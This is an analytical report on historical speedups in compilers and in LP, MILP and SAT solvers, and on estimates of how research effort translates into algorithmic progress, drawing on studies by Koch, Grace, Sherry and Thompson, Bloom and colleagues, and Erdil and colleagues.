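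There doesn't seem to be a public comparison of many GCC and LLVM versions, up to those of 2026, on a large set of ordinary programs. Recent tests more often compare current compilers with each other. For example, *SoCal* (2026), a paper on arranging tree-shaped data in memory, compares Clang 23.1.3 with GCC 16.2.0. A program that adds up the values in a tree took 0.72 to 1.29 times as long when compiled with Clang as with GCC, depending on the configuration. Switching compilers can therefore change a particular program's speed more than the ten years of progress that Kapoulkine measured.

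### Much larger speedups

Racket, a programming language descended from Scheme, seems to have sped up much faster than Proebsting's law predicts. In *Racket performance improvement over 17 years*, samth (2021) ran a program that draws the Mandelbrot fractal on versions from January 2004 and February 2021. The running time fell from 18.6 seconds to 1.2, a speedup of 15.7 times, or a doubling of speed every 4.3 years.

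This result comes from a single program, and Racket started far behind faster languages. A programmer who needed speed in 2004 could have written the same program in C. The 2004 version of Racket ran programs through an interpreter, which carries out a program step by step instead of translating it into machine code first. The 2021 version used the compiler from Chez Scheme, a related language that dates from the 1980s. As samth notes, a speedup this large required a completely different implementation. The speedup resembles the jump in CPLEX 6.5, when developers built decades of published research into one product.

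Just-in-time compilers have brought similar gains to other languages. In Python, the expression x + y could mean adding integers, adding fractions or joining two pieces of text, and an interpreter has to check which one every time. A just-in-time compiler monitors the program as it runs. If a frequently run loop always adds fractions, the compiler generates machine code for that case, with a quick check that the types haven't changed.

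Moving from a basic implementation to an optimizing one can easily make a program ten times faster, but a language can make this move only once. The V language has its own simple compiler, which does almost no optimization, and can also translate programs into C for Clang to optimize. In tests by da Silva and colleagues, the same program took about 3,200 seconds with the simple compiler and 270 seconds when compiled through C.

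The most extreme example is from Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*. They began with a four-line matrix calculation in Python. According to Mytton's *Paper notes* on the article, rewriting it in C made it 47 times faster, and the final version was 62,806 times faster than the original. FastCode (2024) gives the steps for a version used in teaching, which multiplies two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns each:

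| Version | Seconds | Speedup from this step | Source of the speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | – |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | Language |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | Language |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 | Programmer |
| Optimization flags | 54.6 | 3.3 | Compiler |
| Loops split across cores | 3.04 | 18 | Programmer and hardware |
| Matrices divided into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3 | Programmer |
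| Automatic vectorization | 0.70 | 1.9 | Compiler and hardware |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | Programmer and hardware |

The total speedup here is about 53,000-fold. The two steps that turn on compiler optimizations contribute a factor of about 6. Changing the programming language contributes a factor of 18 (47 in the published version), and the programmer's changes, which rely heavily on the hardware, contribute about 480. *Practical Matrix Multiplication and the Roofline Model* (Xu, 2024) lists hardware with 18 processor cores.

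All the versions date from roughly the same time, so the example measures how much speed a naive program wastes, not how quickly compilers improved. Matrix multiplication also suits modern hardware unusually well and Python unusually badly. *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), from the makers of PyPy, a just-in-time compiler for Python, warns that such a test should give "very exaggerated results". In practice, a programmer could call Intel's ready-made library, which does the multiplication in 0.41 seconds. Leiserson and colleagues expect future gains from software to be uneven, with diminishing returns.

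### Why progress on existing code is slow

A solver can use any method that gives the right answer, but a compiler has to start from the method the programmer chose. In the shop example, the business may already store the total number of items sold. Multiplying that by p + d would give the answer without a loop, but the compiler cannot determine that the stored number is the sum of the quantities. It can only remove waste from the loop, and a few standard optimizations remove most of that waste.

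In *The Future of Compiler Optimization*, written around 2010, the compiler researcher Regehr expected few if any major speedups from better register allocation or inlining, historically two of the most important optimizations. He called progress "excruciatingly slow" despite hundreds of papers a year.

The compiler must also preserve the program's behaviour, which rules out some useful changes. Vectorizing the shop's loop changes the order of the additions. This is harmless with integers, but it can change a floating-point total because floating-point numbers have limited precision. A standard 64-bit floating-point number can't represent 10¹⁶ + 1, so adding 1 to 10¹⁶ leaves it unchanged, however often this is repeated. Adding 1 + 1 first and then adding the result to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶ + 2. C compilers therefore keep floating-point additions in their original order unless the programmer allows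 them to change it.

The matrix example has a different obstacle, which is that the matrices might overlap in memory. The C function receives the addresses of two input matrices and of the result, and the code doesn't guarantee that they are separate. If the result overlapped one of the inputs, reordering the loops could change the answer. Before reordering them, the compiler has to prove that there is no overlap or add a run-time check. It can't always find such a proof, because no general method can decide whether two programs always behave the same.

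A compiler can give strict guarantees without losing much speed, however. CompCert is a C compiler mathematically proven to preserve the program's behaviour in translation. *A formally verified compiler back-end (2009)* reports that CompCert's compiled code was more than twice as fast as unoptimized code from GCC 4.0.1, and only 12% slower than GCC's code at -O2. The test set was small, but the result suggests again that the basic optimizations provide most of the benefit.

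Compile time also limits progress. A programmer may rebuild a program many times a day, so developers reject optimizations that take too long. If build time rises in proportion to code size, a program a thousand times the size of Kapoulkine's library would take about 22 minutes to build at -O2 instead of about 10. Many users would not accept that increase for a 13% speedup.

Compilers can produce faster programs if given more time. The order in which a compiler applies its optimizations affects the result, but trying every order would take far too long, so ordinary compilers rely on quick rules, most of them written by hand and some now found by machine learning. *Beyond the Phase Ordering Problem (2024)* describes a search for the best code that existing optimizations can produce. The resulting programs ran more than 20% faster than LLVM's and more than 30% faster than GCC's. If that held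 for programs in general, it would equal more than a decade of progress at the pace Kapoulkine found.

SAT solvers can also help compilers optimize code. A tool called a superoptimizer uses a solver to check whether a shorter sequence of instructions would have the same effect as a given one. This is slow, but the tool can store the answers in a table for later use. Regehr was not impressed by the first results, which were mostly known optimizations, but he thought a better design could replace about half of the optimizations in LLVM.

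Profile-guided optimization requires the programmer to compile the program, run it on typical data to record which parts are busiest, and compile it again with that record. In tests with Clang, da Silva and colleagues found that programs often ran about twice as fast when they later followed the same path as in the trial run. The benefit shrank as the paths diverged. One of their four programs was more than 2.2 times faster on the recorded path but slower than the ordinary version on very different ones.

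Arch Robison's 2001 paper, *Impact of Economics on Compiler Optimization*, argues that many other optimizations work but help too few people to justify their cost in a general-purpose compiler, and that writing a special compiler for each audience would cost even more. Suppose a new optimization makes 1% of programs 20% faster. The average gain is only 0.2%, but the compiler has to look for the opportunity in every program, and its developers have to maintain the extra code for years. Robison suggested letting programmers define optimizations for their own code. GCC's settings fit his argument fairly well. Version 4.5.0 had 174 optimization options, and -O2 turned on only 91 of them.

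Finally, programmers may use better compilers to write simpler code instead of faster programs. In the shop example, inlining removes the overhead of calling the separate cost function, so the programmer can keep it for readability. Regehr argues that good research often makes convenient features, such as integers of unlimited size, fast enough to use. Pugh similarly replied to Proebsting that optimizations like these also make programmers more productive.

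Tests that recompile old source code don't measure this benefit. For a rough estimate of its size, samth's Racket experiment also included a version of the Mandelbrot program that uses features added to the language since 2004. It ran in 0.26 seconds, 4.6 times faster than the old code on the same modern compiler. The programmer time that compilers have saved is much harder to measure. *[Research] [Tech] Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* (2005) sets Proebsting's law beside a claim that programmer productivity doubles every six years, but none of the tests described here measured productivity.

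## Did the gains slow down over time?

Gains in linear programming slowed markedly after about 2001, although the latest solver releases may have brought some recovery. Progress in integer programming has been uneven since a burst in the late 1990s. Researchers still disagree about whether gains in SAT solving have slowed, and compiler gains have been slow throughout. Comparisons between periods are rough because nearly every period has its own test set.

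### Doubling times by period

The last column of this table is arithmetic: the published speedups converted to a constant rate. Proebsting's 18 years is his own figure.

| Software and period | Comparison | Speedup | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP, 1987–2001 | XMP to CPLEX 7.1, several test sets | about 1,000 | 1.4 |
| LP, 1997–2001 | CPLEX, 677 models | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| LP, 2001–2020 | Best old solver against best new, 56 problems | 9 | 6.3 |
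| LP, 2024–2026 | Gurobi 12.0 to 14.0, private models | 1.24 | 6.5 |
| MILP, 1991–2007 | CPLEX 1.2 to 11.0, 1,734 models | 67.9 | 2.6 |
| MILP, 1997–2002 | CPLEX 5.0 to 8.0, 758 models | 12 | 1.4 |
| MILP, 2002–2012 | CPLEX 8.0 to 12.5, 2,928 models | 4.71 | 4.5 |
| MILP, 2001–2020 | Best old solver against best new, 105 problems | 50 | 3.5 |
| MILP, 2024–2026 | Gurobi 12.0 to 14.0, private models | 1.36 | 4.5 |
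| Compilers, 36 years to 1998 | Optimization on against off, assumed ratio | 4 | 18 |
| Compilers, 2010–2020 | LLVM 2.7 to 11, one library | 1.13 | about 60 |

No two rows for the same kind of software share a test set. The best-matched rows are LP and MILP for 2001 to 2020, where the same team tested both kinds of solver on the same computer under the same rules. They show that MILP improved faster than LP, but not whether either slowed down.

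Combining rows can give misleading results because the speedups were measured differently. The 50-fold MILP speedup for 2001 to 2020 comes from comparing the best of several products over 24 hours. The 4.71-fold speedup for 2002 to 2012 comes from a single product with a time limit of under three hours, which makes it too low. Dividing the first by the second therefore gives an unreliable speedup of more than tenfold for the last eight years, or a doubling every 2.3 years.

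The two compiler rows are even less comparable, because Proebsting compared optimized with unoptimized code, while Kapoulkine compared an old compiler with a new one. The rise in doubling time from 18 years to about 60 (Kapoulkine rounded his own result to 50) is therefore not evidence that compiler gains slowed down.

### The slowdown in linear programming

The LP doubling time seems to lengthen from 1.4 years to 3.3 and then to 6.3, but the first increase may not be real. The 1.4 years includes the switch from XMP to CPLEX, and the 3.3 years comes from a different set of models. In the breakdown that Grötschel reproduced, CPLEX became 22 times faster between 1988 and 1997, a doubling every 2.0 years, and then another 3.7 times faster by 2001, a doubling every 2.1 years, so the pace barely changed before 2001.

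The slowdown after 2001 is much harder to explain away. Solvers became nine times faster by 2020, but they would have become about 700 times faster if they had continued to double in speed every 2.1 years. Bixby himself also described no significant improvement between 2004 and about 2015.

The main evidence against a slowdown is Gurobi's claim, on its web page *Unmatched Performance*, of a 52-fold LP speedup from version 1.1 to 14.0. Over 17 years, that is a doubling every 3.0 years. The figure covers only models in the company's over-100-second group, and it counts each unsolved model as taking ten times the time limit. Gurobi's first four major versions used only dual simplex by default, while later ones run several methods at once. The best solvers of 2001 already included a barrier method, so part of the 52-fold gain probably came from Gurobi catching up with older solvers.

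Gains between individual releases give a closer look at recent years. Gurobi (2022) and the company's later announcements give these average speedups over the previous version, where "hard" means models that take more than 100 seconds:

| Version | LP, all | LP, hard | MILP, all | MILP, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi 9.5 | 14% | 54% | 15% | 27% |
| Gurobi 10.0 | 10% | 25% | 13% | 24% |
| Gurobi 12.0 | 2 to 4% | – | 13% | 19% |
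| Gurobi 13.0 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 8% | 16% |
| Gurobi 14.0 | 23% | – | 26% | – |

LP gains almost disappeared by version 13.0 and then jumped in version 14.0, but Gurobi doesn't state which models the 14.0 averages cover. If they cover only hard models, the LP gain is slightly smaller than the one in version 10.0, and the recovery is less impressive.

### Integer programming's uneven course

MILP solvers improved fastest around 1998, when CPLEX 6.5 incorporated decades of published research, and more slowly over the following decade. The later figures don't show a clear trend, partly because the vendors keep changing their tests. For example, Gurobi claimed that version 13.0 solved MILPs 92 times as fast as version 1.1. A further 26% speedup in version 14.0 should have raised that figure to about 116, but the company reports 84. Between the two measurements, it changed both the set of test models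 and the computer, from a four-core machine to an eight-core one.

Gurobi (2021) charts the performance of ten versions of its solver, from 1.1 to 9.5, on a single test set with a limit of 10,000 seconds. The number of unsolved models fell from 1,259 to 796 by version 5.0, 356 by version 7.0 and 122 by version 9.5. The chart leaves out 1,581 models that none of the versions could solve. Including them, the number of unsolved models fell from 2,840 to 1,703, a drop of 40% instead of 90%. The biggest drop between successive versions was 279 models, from 6.0 to 7.0, while the last two were only 40 and 54. That hints at a slowdown after about version 8.0, although the intervals between versions differ in length and the remaining models are presumably harder.

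### Why SAT has no doubling time

Calculating a doubling time requires knowing how long old and new solvers take on the same problems. SAT comparisons that cover long periods count solved problems instead, because few problems are suitable for timing solvers made twenty years apart.

Over shorter periods, a direct comparison is possible. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2013) used results from the SAT Competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011. She found 189 cases in which an industrial problem or a handcrafted puzzle appeared in two consecutive competitions, and compared the fastest time from each competition.

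| | 2007–2009 | 2009–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 138 | 51 |
| Average later time ÷ earlier time | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Yearly reduction in time | 13% | 36% |
| Doubling time (arithmetic) | 4.8 years | 1.6 years |

The sharp acceleration in these figures may not be real, because the organizers changed the computers in 2011 and the second comparison covers far fewer problems. Developers could also have tuned their solvers to problems that were reused, though Grace doubts that this mattered much, because solvers improved more on randomly generated problems, which are new each time. Her summary gives 5 to 15% a year, lower than the 19% she calculates for both periods combined. Four years of such scattered results aren't enough to show whether SAT reached a plateau after the mid-2000s, and the later counts of solved problems are consistent with either answer.

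Compilers never had a comparable period of fast gains, at least for C and C++. JavaScript, the language of web pages, is an exception. A commenter in an online discussion of Grace's report, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, cited a benchmark on which the browser Chrome 21 (2012) was 134 times faster than the first release of Firefox (2002) on the same hardware. That is a doubling every 1.4 years, as fast as LP at its best. But another participant pointed out that much of this probably came from applying well-known techniques to a new technology, as Racket did later.

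### Have the big ideas run out?

A slowdown could mean that developers have used up the ideas that help nearly everyone. A solver can adopt the dual simplex method or cutting planes only once. The timing fits this explanation in both MILP, where the doubling time rose from 1.4 years to 4.5 after CPLEX 6.5, and LP, where Koch and colleagues saw little theoretical progress after 2001.

If this is right, recent ideas should bring only small gains even on the problems they help, and a new family of methods should restart progress. The first-order method PDHG could test the second prediction, but it is too new to show whether LP as a whole has sped up. If Gurobi's figures are accurate, dual simplex became 24% faster in version 14.0, so old methods still had a fair amount of room to improve.

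A related explanation is that new ideas still produce large speedups, but on fewer problems. Koch and colleagues report that developers generally find this. An idea that doubles the speed on only 7% of models raises the geometric mean speed by 5%, so it would take 14 such ideas, each helping a different 7%, to double that mean.

Telling these two explanations apart would require vendors to publish the share of models that each new idea affects and the speedup on those models. Over the years, the speedup should shrink if big ideas have run out, whereas the share should shrink if new ideas have become narrower. IBM gave both numbers for one change in CPLEX 12.10, but a single change can't show a trend. For MILP, the better explanation seems to be that new ideas have become narrower, since developers observe this directly and solvers still get faster with each release.

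### Easy problems reach a floor

A problem that takes a hundredth of a second can't save anyone much more time. Grace includes records that the GRASP developer João Marques-Silva collected for individual SAT problems. These are some of the times in seconds:

| Problem | 1994 | 1996 | 1998 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf1355-638 | 1,805 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| dubois100 | over 3,000 | 11.85 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
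| 2dlx__bug005 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | 2.9 |
| c6288 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 |

The first problem became about 16,000 times faster in two years and then only 11 times faster in the next five. The third showed no progress at all until it suddenly became easy. (It is unclear which computers produced these times, and Marques-Silva chose the problems to illustrate fast progress.)

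Koch and colleagues describe a similar life cycle for MILP problems. When a previously unsolvable problem is first solved, the reason is almost always a better algorithm. Algorithms and hardware then both reduce the solution time until the problem is easy, and any further gains come mostly from hardware. Average speedups leave out the first step, which has no finite speedup, and problems that are already easy pull the average down. For example, the enormous LP zib03 first took 139 days to solve and now takes 16.5 hours on a machine with 88 cores. That speedup of about 200 times doesn't include the progress that made the first solution possible.

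The floor probably doesn't explain the whole slowdown. If it did, gains on hard problems should have held steady while the overall average fell. But from Gurobi 9.5 to 13.0, the LP gain on hard models fell from 54% to 3.9%, and the MILP gain fell from 27% to 16%.

Grace also found larger gains on harder SAT problems. Those that initially took under a second improved by 9% a year, and those that took more than 100 seconds improved by 24% a year. Some of this difference could be chance, because a problem that happened to run slowly in the first competition is likely to run faster in the next. On one of her two measures, the easiest types of random problem became slower on average, while the hardest took about an eighth as long as before. Chance would produce that kind of contrast, although it probably doesn't account for all of it.

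### Hardware moved in another direction

Until the early 2000s, each new processor made almost any program faster. Since then, much of the improvement has come from adding cores, which help MILP solvers mainly when the search tree is large. MILP developers mainly try to make that tree smaller. Of the 339 problems that Koch and colleagues considered, the old solvers solved 2 without branching and the new ones solved 25. Without branching, there is little work to divide among extra cores. On 13 of the newly solvable problems, even the best new solver needed more than half an hour, and on four of these it was fastest with a single thread.

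Hardware could also affect the search for new algorithms. In the Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that there are always plenty of decent ideas, but that researchers can't explore most of them until computers are fast enough. If so, slower growth in hardware would eventually slow progress in algorithms too. Hanson's proposed test is that parallel algorithms should keep improving faster than serial ones, because parallel hardware has kept improving while gains in serial hardware have slowed.

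Recent LP results only partly support this. PDHG, which suits parallel hardware, had the largest LP gain in Gurobi 14.0, but the mostly serial dual simplex method gained slightly more than the barrier method. One release is too little evidence to judge by. A more direct test would run the same old and new solvers on a computer from 2001 and on a modern one. If the slowdown appeared only on the modern machine, hardware would be the likely cause. Koch and colleagues could not run this test because none of the new solvers work on the old 32-bit computers.

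All four explanations leave out changes in research effort, but a change in the number of people working on solvers could also speed up or slow down progress.

### Two wider surveys

Solvers might be unusual among algorithms. Grace surveyed six areas: SAT, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring large numbers, operations research and machine learning. In many of them, better algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. Chess programs, for example, gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and roughly half of that seems to have come from hardware.

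Grace's figure for MILP, a doubling in speed every year, is probably too optimistic because it rests on Bixby's chained comparison of CPLEX versions. Lodi's direct comparison, which errs toward understating progress, gives a doubling every 2.6 years. Grace warns that people tend to report on algorithms that have improved a lot, including those for MILP. She also points out that progress that slows by one measure always accelerates by another. For example, a solver that goes from 100 seconds to 50 and then to 25 has doubled in speed twice, but the second step saved half as much time as the first.

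Sherry and Thompson tried to avoid this selection problem in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). They objected that the US president's science advisers had drawn broad conclusions about algorithms from linear solvers alone. Using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, they identified 113 "families" of algorithms, where those in each family give exact solutions to the same problem. They counted an improvement only if it reduced how fast the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the problem.

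Gains on the maximum subarray problem were large but ended in 1982. The task is to find the unbroken stretch with the largest sum in a list of n positive and negative numbers. The obvious method, from 1977, adds up the numbers between every possible start and end point, which takes about n³ steps. Better methods reduced this to n² and then to n × log n, and in 1982 Jay Kadane found one that takes about n steps. It goes through the list once and resets the running total to zero whenever it becomes negative. Going from n³ to n steps is a millionfold speedup for a thousand numbers and a trillionfold speedup for a million, compared with about 30,000-fold for hardware over 30 years, according to a talk reported by the Computing Community Consortium (2024). No method can improve on n, because any method has to read the whole list.

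Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, even on large problems. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because a method whose steps had grown exponentially gave way to one whose steps grew much more slowly. The typical rate depends heavily on the size of the problem:

| Problem size (n) | Median improvement per year | Doubling time in years (arithmetic) | Families that beat hardware |
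|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 12 | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 5.0 | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 2.8 | 43% |

Dropping constant factors could have exaggerated these gains, since some theoretically faster methods have so much overhead that nobody uses them. Sherry and Thompson checked this by reconstructing the actual number of steps for 65% of the families and got nearly the same results.

Sherry and Thompson also found a slowdown. Researchers improved 34% of known algorithm families in the 1970s, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms could not be improved further, that the easier discoveries had already been made, or that researchers had turned to approximate methods. Algorithms for the maximum subarray problem have clearly reached their limit, but most solvers are far from any known limit of this kind.

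Sherry and Thompson's measure also leaves out most of the progress in solvers. Presolve, better pivoting rules and sparse linear algebra can make a solver many times faster without improving its worst case. They count a family's move from one exponential method to another as zero improvement, because large problems still take too long to solve in the worst case. The best known worst-case guarantees for SAT and integer programming are still exponential, so the 50-fold speedup in MILP would count as no progress. Some of the families that show no improvement by this measure may therefore have become much faster in practice.

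## Did progress per researcher fall?

Progress per researcher almost certainly fell in linear programming, where solvers improved more slowly while the number of people publishing on it grew. It probably fell in SAT solving too. But extra research can still make solvers faster even when each researcher achieves less. According to the main published estimates, doubling research effort eventually makes LP solvers about twice as fast and SAT solvers about twelve times as fast. Both estimates rest on very little data, and the one for SAT is probably too high.

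### When ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. Its best-known example is Moore's law. Keeping chip density doubling on schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher now contributes less than an eighteenth as much.

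The argument uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the efficiency of the technology, which for a solver is its speed on a fixed set of problems. I is research effort, for example the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. If β is above 0, further progress gets harder as the technology improves. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers at the same time helps, and it is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of effort.

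Suppose 100 researchers improve a solver by 20% a year. Here is what happens once the solver is four times as fast:

| β | λ | Yearly growth with 100 researchers | Researchers needed for 20% | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 100 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10% | 200 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 400 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25% | 1,600 | 0.5 |

Ideas get harder to find in every row except the first. In the second row, progress per researcher has halved, but r is 2, because the solver's speed doubled twice while the team needed to double only once.

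An r of 1 matters in forecasts about AI, where better software could supply more research effort. It isn't a turning point for solvers, because a faster solver doesn't do the research for the next version.

Bloom and colleagues' own results show how far research productivity and r can diverge. These figures come from an earlier working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, except for the last column, which is arithmetic and assumes that λ is 1:

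| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Sales of listed US firms, three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the highest r. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the period, while research effort doubled only about four times. Progress per researcher fell quickly because demand for better chips made it worthwhile for the industry to expand its research quickly.

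The result for the US economy is less secure than it looks. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted the equation to the same data and got an r of about 0.25, close to the published 0.32, but they could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Both series rise steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, so 66 years of data help separate β from λ only about as much as three independent observations would. The number of researchers is also an estimate, which Bloom and colleagues got by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college.

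### One growth figure for each solver

Erdil and colleagues at the research organization Epoch AI also estimated r for SAT and LP solvers. They had only one figure for efficiency growth in each field. For LP they used Koch and colleagues' ninefold speedup over 20 years, a doubling every 6.3 years. For SAT they assumed a doubling every two years from 1997 to 2018. They measured effort by counting the people who published papers under "boolean satisfiability problem" or "linear programming" in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications.

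The simplest estimate of r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If both grow at constant rates, the left side of Jones's equation is constant, so the extra researchers on the right side must exactly offset the harder problems. Then β × growth of A = λ × growth of I, so the growth of A divided by the growth of I equals λ/β.

This simple ratio is 4.17 for SAT and 1.51 for LP. If SAT solvers double in speed every 2 years, and speed doubles 4.17 times for each doubling of authors, the number of authors doubles every 8.3 years, a continuous growth rate of about 8% a year. The same calculation for LP gives 9.5 years, or about 7% a year. Over the periods studied, the number of authors grew nearly sixfold in SAT and just over fourfold in LP. If the solvers improved at a constant pace, progress per author fell by more than three quarters in both fields.

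The simple ratio gives no range of uncertainty, so Erdil and colleagues also used Bayesian estimation. They started with very broad assumptions about β and λ, which put r between 0.03 and 37.5 with 90% probability, and then updated them with the one growth figure for each field:

| | SAT | LP |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ratio | 4.17 | 1.51 |
| Median estimate of r | 3.54 | 1.08 |
| 90% interval for r | 1.28 to 6.90 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
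| Median estimate of β | 0.65 | 1.29 |

One figure narrowed the range a great deal, but it is still very wide for LP. Doubling the speed of LP solvers takes a sixteenfold increase in researchers at the bottom of the range and a 25% increase at the top.

The true uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest, because they assume that the doubling times and author counts are correct. One figure per field also can't show whether Jones's equation describes that field. Erdil and colleagues warn that the results also depend on their starting assumptions. They had to choose a normal timescale for progress, and the method tends to attribute progress much slower than that to diminishing returns. They also assumed that β is positive, so their results are not evidence that ideas in these fields are getting harder to find.

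Forecasters have used the results anyway. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, sets r to 1.25 for software based on this work. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues rely on later estimates for AI research itself.

### Where the two-year doubling time for SAT came from

Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers, which nobody had measured. They combined Moore's law, taking hardware efficiency to double every two years, with one sentence from the abstract of the Time Leap Challenge. It states that progress in algorithms has had "at least as much impact as the progress on the hardware side".

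But hardware sped up the solvers in that test at far below that rate. Doubling every two years would give a thousandfold gain over the two decades between the test's computers, whereas Koch and colleagues measured a hardware speedup of only about 20 times between a Pentium III and a modern desktop. Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, and many of the added transistors went into extra cores, which barely help old solvers.

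If better algorithms sped up SAT solvers by the same factor of 20, solver speed doubled every 4.6 years, and the simple ratio falls from 4.17 to 1.8. The old computer in the Time Leap Challenge had about half the clock speed of the Pentium III used for the LP test, so a factor of 40 might be fairer. With that factor, speed doubled every 3.8 years and the ratio is 2.2.

The table shows how the ratio depends on the doubling time if the number of authors doubles every 8.3 years:

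| Basis for the doubling time | Years | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Grace's repeated competition problems, 2009–2011 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Moore's law, as Erdil and colleagues assumed | 2 | 4.2 |
| Algorithms worth a 40-fold hardware speedup | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Algorithms worth a 20-fold hardware speedup | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Grace's repeated competition problems, 2007–2009 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Break-even | 8.3 | 1 |

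The simple ratio falls to 1 if solver speed doubled only every 8.3 years, as the number of authors did. Solvers would then have become less than six times faster in 21 years, which seems too little. In the Time Leap Challenge, the new software sped up solving at least as much as the new machine did, by a factor of 20 or more. A simple ratio of around 2 therefore seems more reasonable than 4, as long as the number of authors is a good measure of effort.

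### Do authors make solvers faster?

The number of paper authors is a questionable measure of research effort for LP in particular. Small teams at a few companies write the leading LP codes, and much of their engineering work never appears in a paper. Many papers on linear programming apply it to problems such as planning bus routes or blending animal feed, so their authors may be counted without having made any solver faster.

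Erdil and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe it as largely unsolvable with current methods. They note that one could count either the people working on the best chess engines or everyone in the world who researches game-playing programs. The narrow count often grows much faster in a young field, because it starts from a lower base. In a mature field like LP, it might grow more slowly than the broad count, because a company can keep a solver team at the same size for years while universities produce more papers on the subject.

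LP solver speedups are better documented than SAT solver speedups, and they slowed over time, which the ninefold average doesn't show. We can use this slowdown to make another rough estimate of r, with a method similar to Bloom and colleagues'. CPLEX doubled in speed every 2.1 years from 1988 to 2001, and the best available solvers doubled in speed every 6.3 years from 2001 to 2020. Between the midpoints of these periods, LP solvers doubled in speed about 4.6 times, and the pace fell to a third. If the number of authors doubled every 9.5 years throughout, it grew 3.2-fold over those 16 years, and progress per author fell to about a tenth, or about 3.3 halvings. Dividing the 3.3 halvings by the 4.6 doublings in speed gives a β of 0.71 and, with λ at 1, an r of 1.4.

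The result changes a lot with other assumptions about effort and λ:

| Growth in effort, 1994 to 2010 | r if λ = 1 | r if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 3.2-fold, as for authors | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Tenfold | 0.9 | 0.7 |

If the people who matter are a handful of developers whose number hardly changed, research paid off well and LP slowed because nobody added to the team. If their number grew tenfold, returns were poor. The speed data are the same in both cases. (This is only a rough calculation. The two periods use different test sets, and Erdil and colleagues advise against the method where better data exist, because small errors in the growth rates can change the answer considerably.)

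The same company teams also write integer programming (MILP) solvers, so the result depends on which speedups count as output. MILP solvers doubled in speed every 3.5 years from 2001 to 2020. With the author growth for LP, that gives a simple ratio of 2.7 instead of 1.5. If a team moved developers from LP to MILP, returns would look worse in LP and better in MILP, even if every developer was as productive as before.

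Counting people also leaves out the computers they use. Vendors test changes on thousands of models, tests that would have taken far longer on 1990 machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a broader measure that averages the growth rates of all inputs, weighted by research spending on each. Suppose a solver company spends 80% of its research budget on developers, whose number grows by 7% a year, and 20% on computing, which grows by 30%. Its effort then grows by 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 30% = 11.6% a year. Using that rate instead of 7% would reduce the simple ratio for LP from about 1.5 to just under 1.

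Total spending is easier to find than a breakdown, but doubling it doesn't double the amount of research, because wages rise when a field becomes popular. Bloom and colleagues partly correct for this by dividing spending by wages, but they still assume the newest recruit is as productive as the average researcher.

### A better-measured case

Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, has much better development records than any solver in these studies. Its developers publish the gain in playing strength with each update and test proposed changes on a shared platform called Fishtest. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests completed per day, on the advice of a major contributor to the project. Doubling the engine's computing time adds about 99 Elo points, so they counted an update that adds that many points as doubling its efficiency.

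The Stockfish estimate uses 255 observations from about a decade, compared with one each for SAT and LP. The model also allows for a sudden jump in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. The best fit has a β of 0.48 and a λ of 0.39, which makes r 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is slightly below 1, but a value above 1 can't be ruled out. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI's summary of the paper, says the researchers put more weight on this estimate than on the others.

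Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. The simple ratio of these growth rates is 2.4, nearly three times the fitted r.

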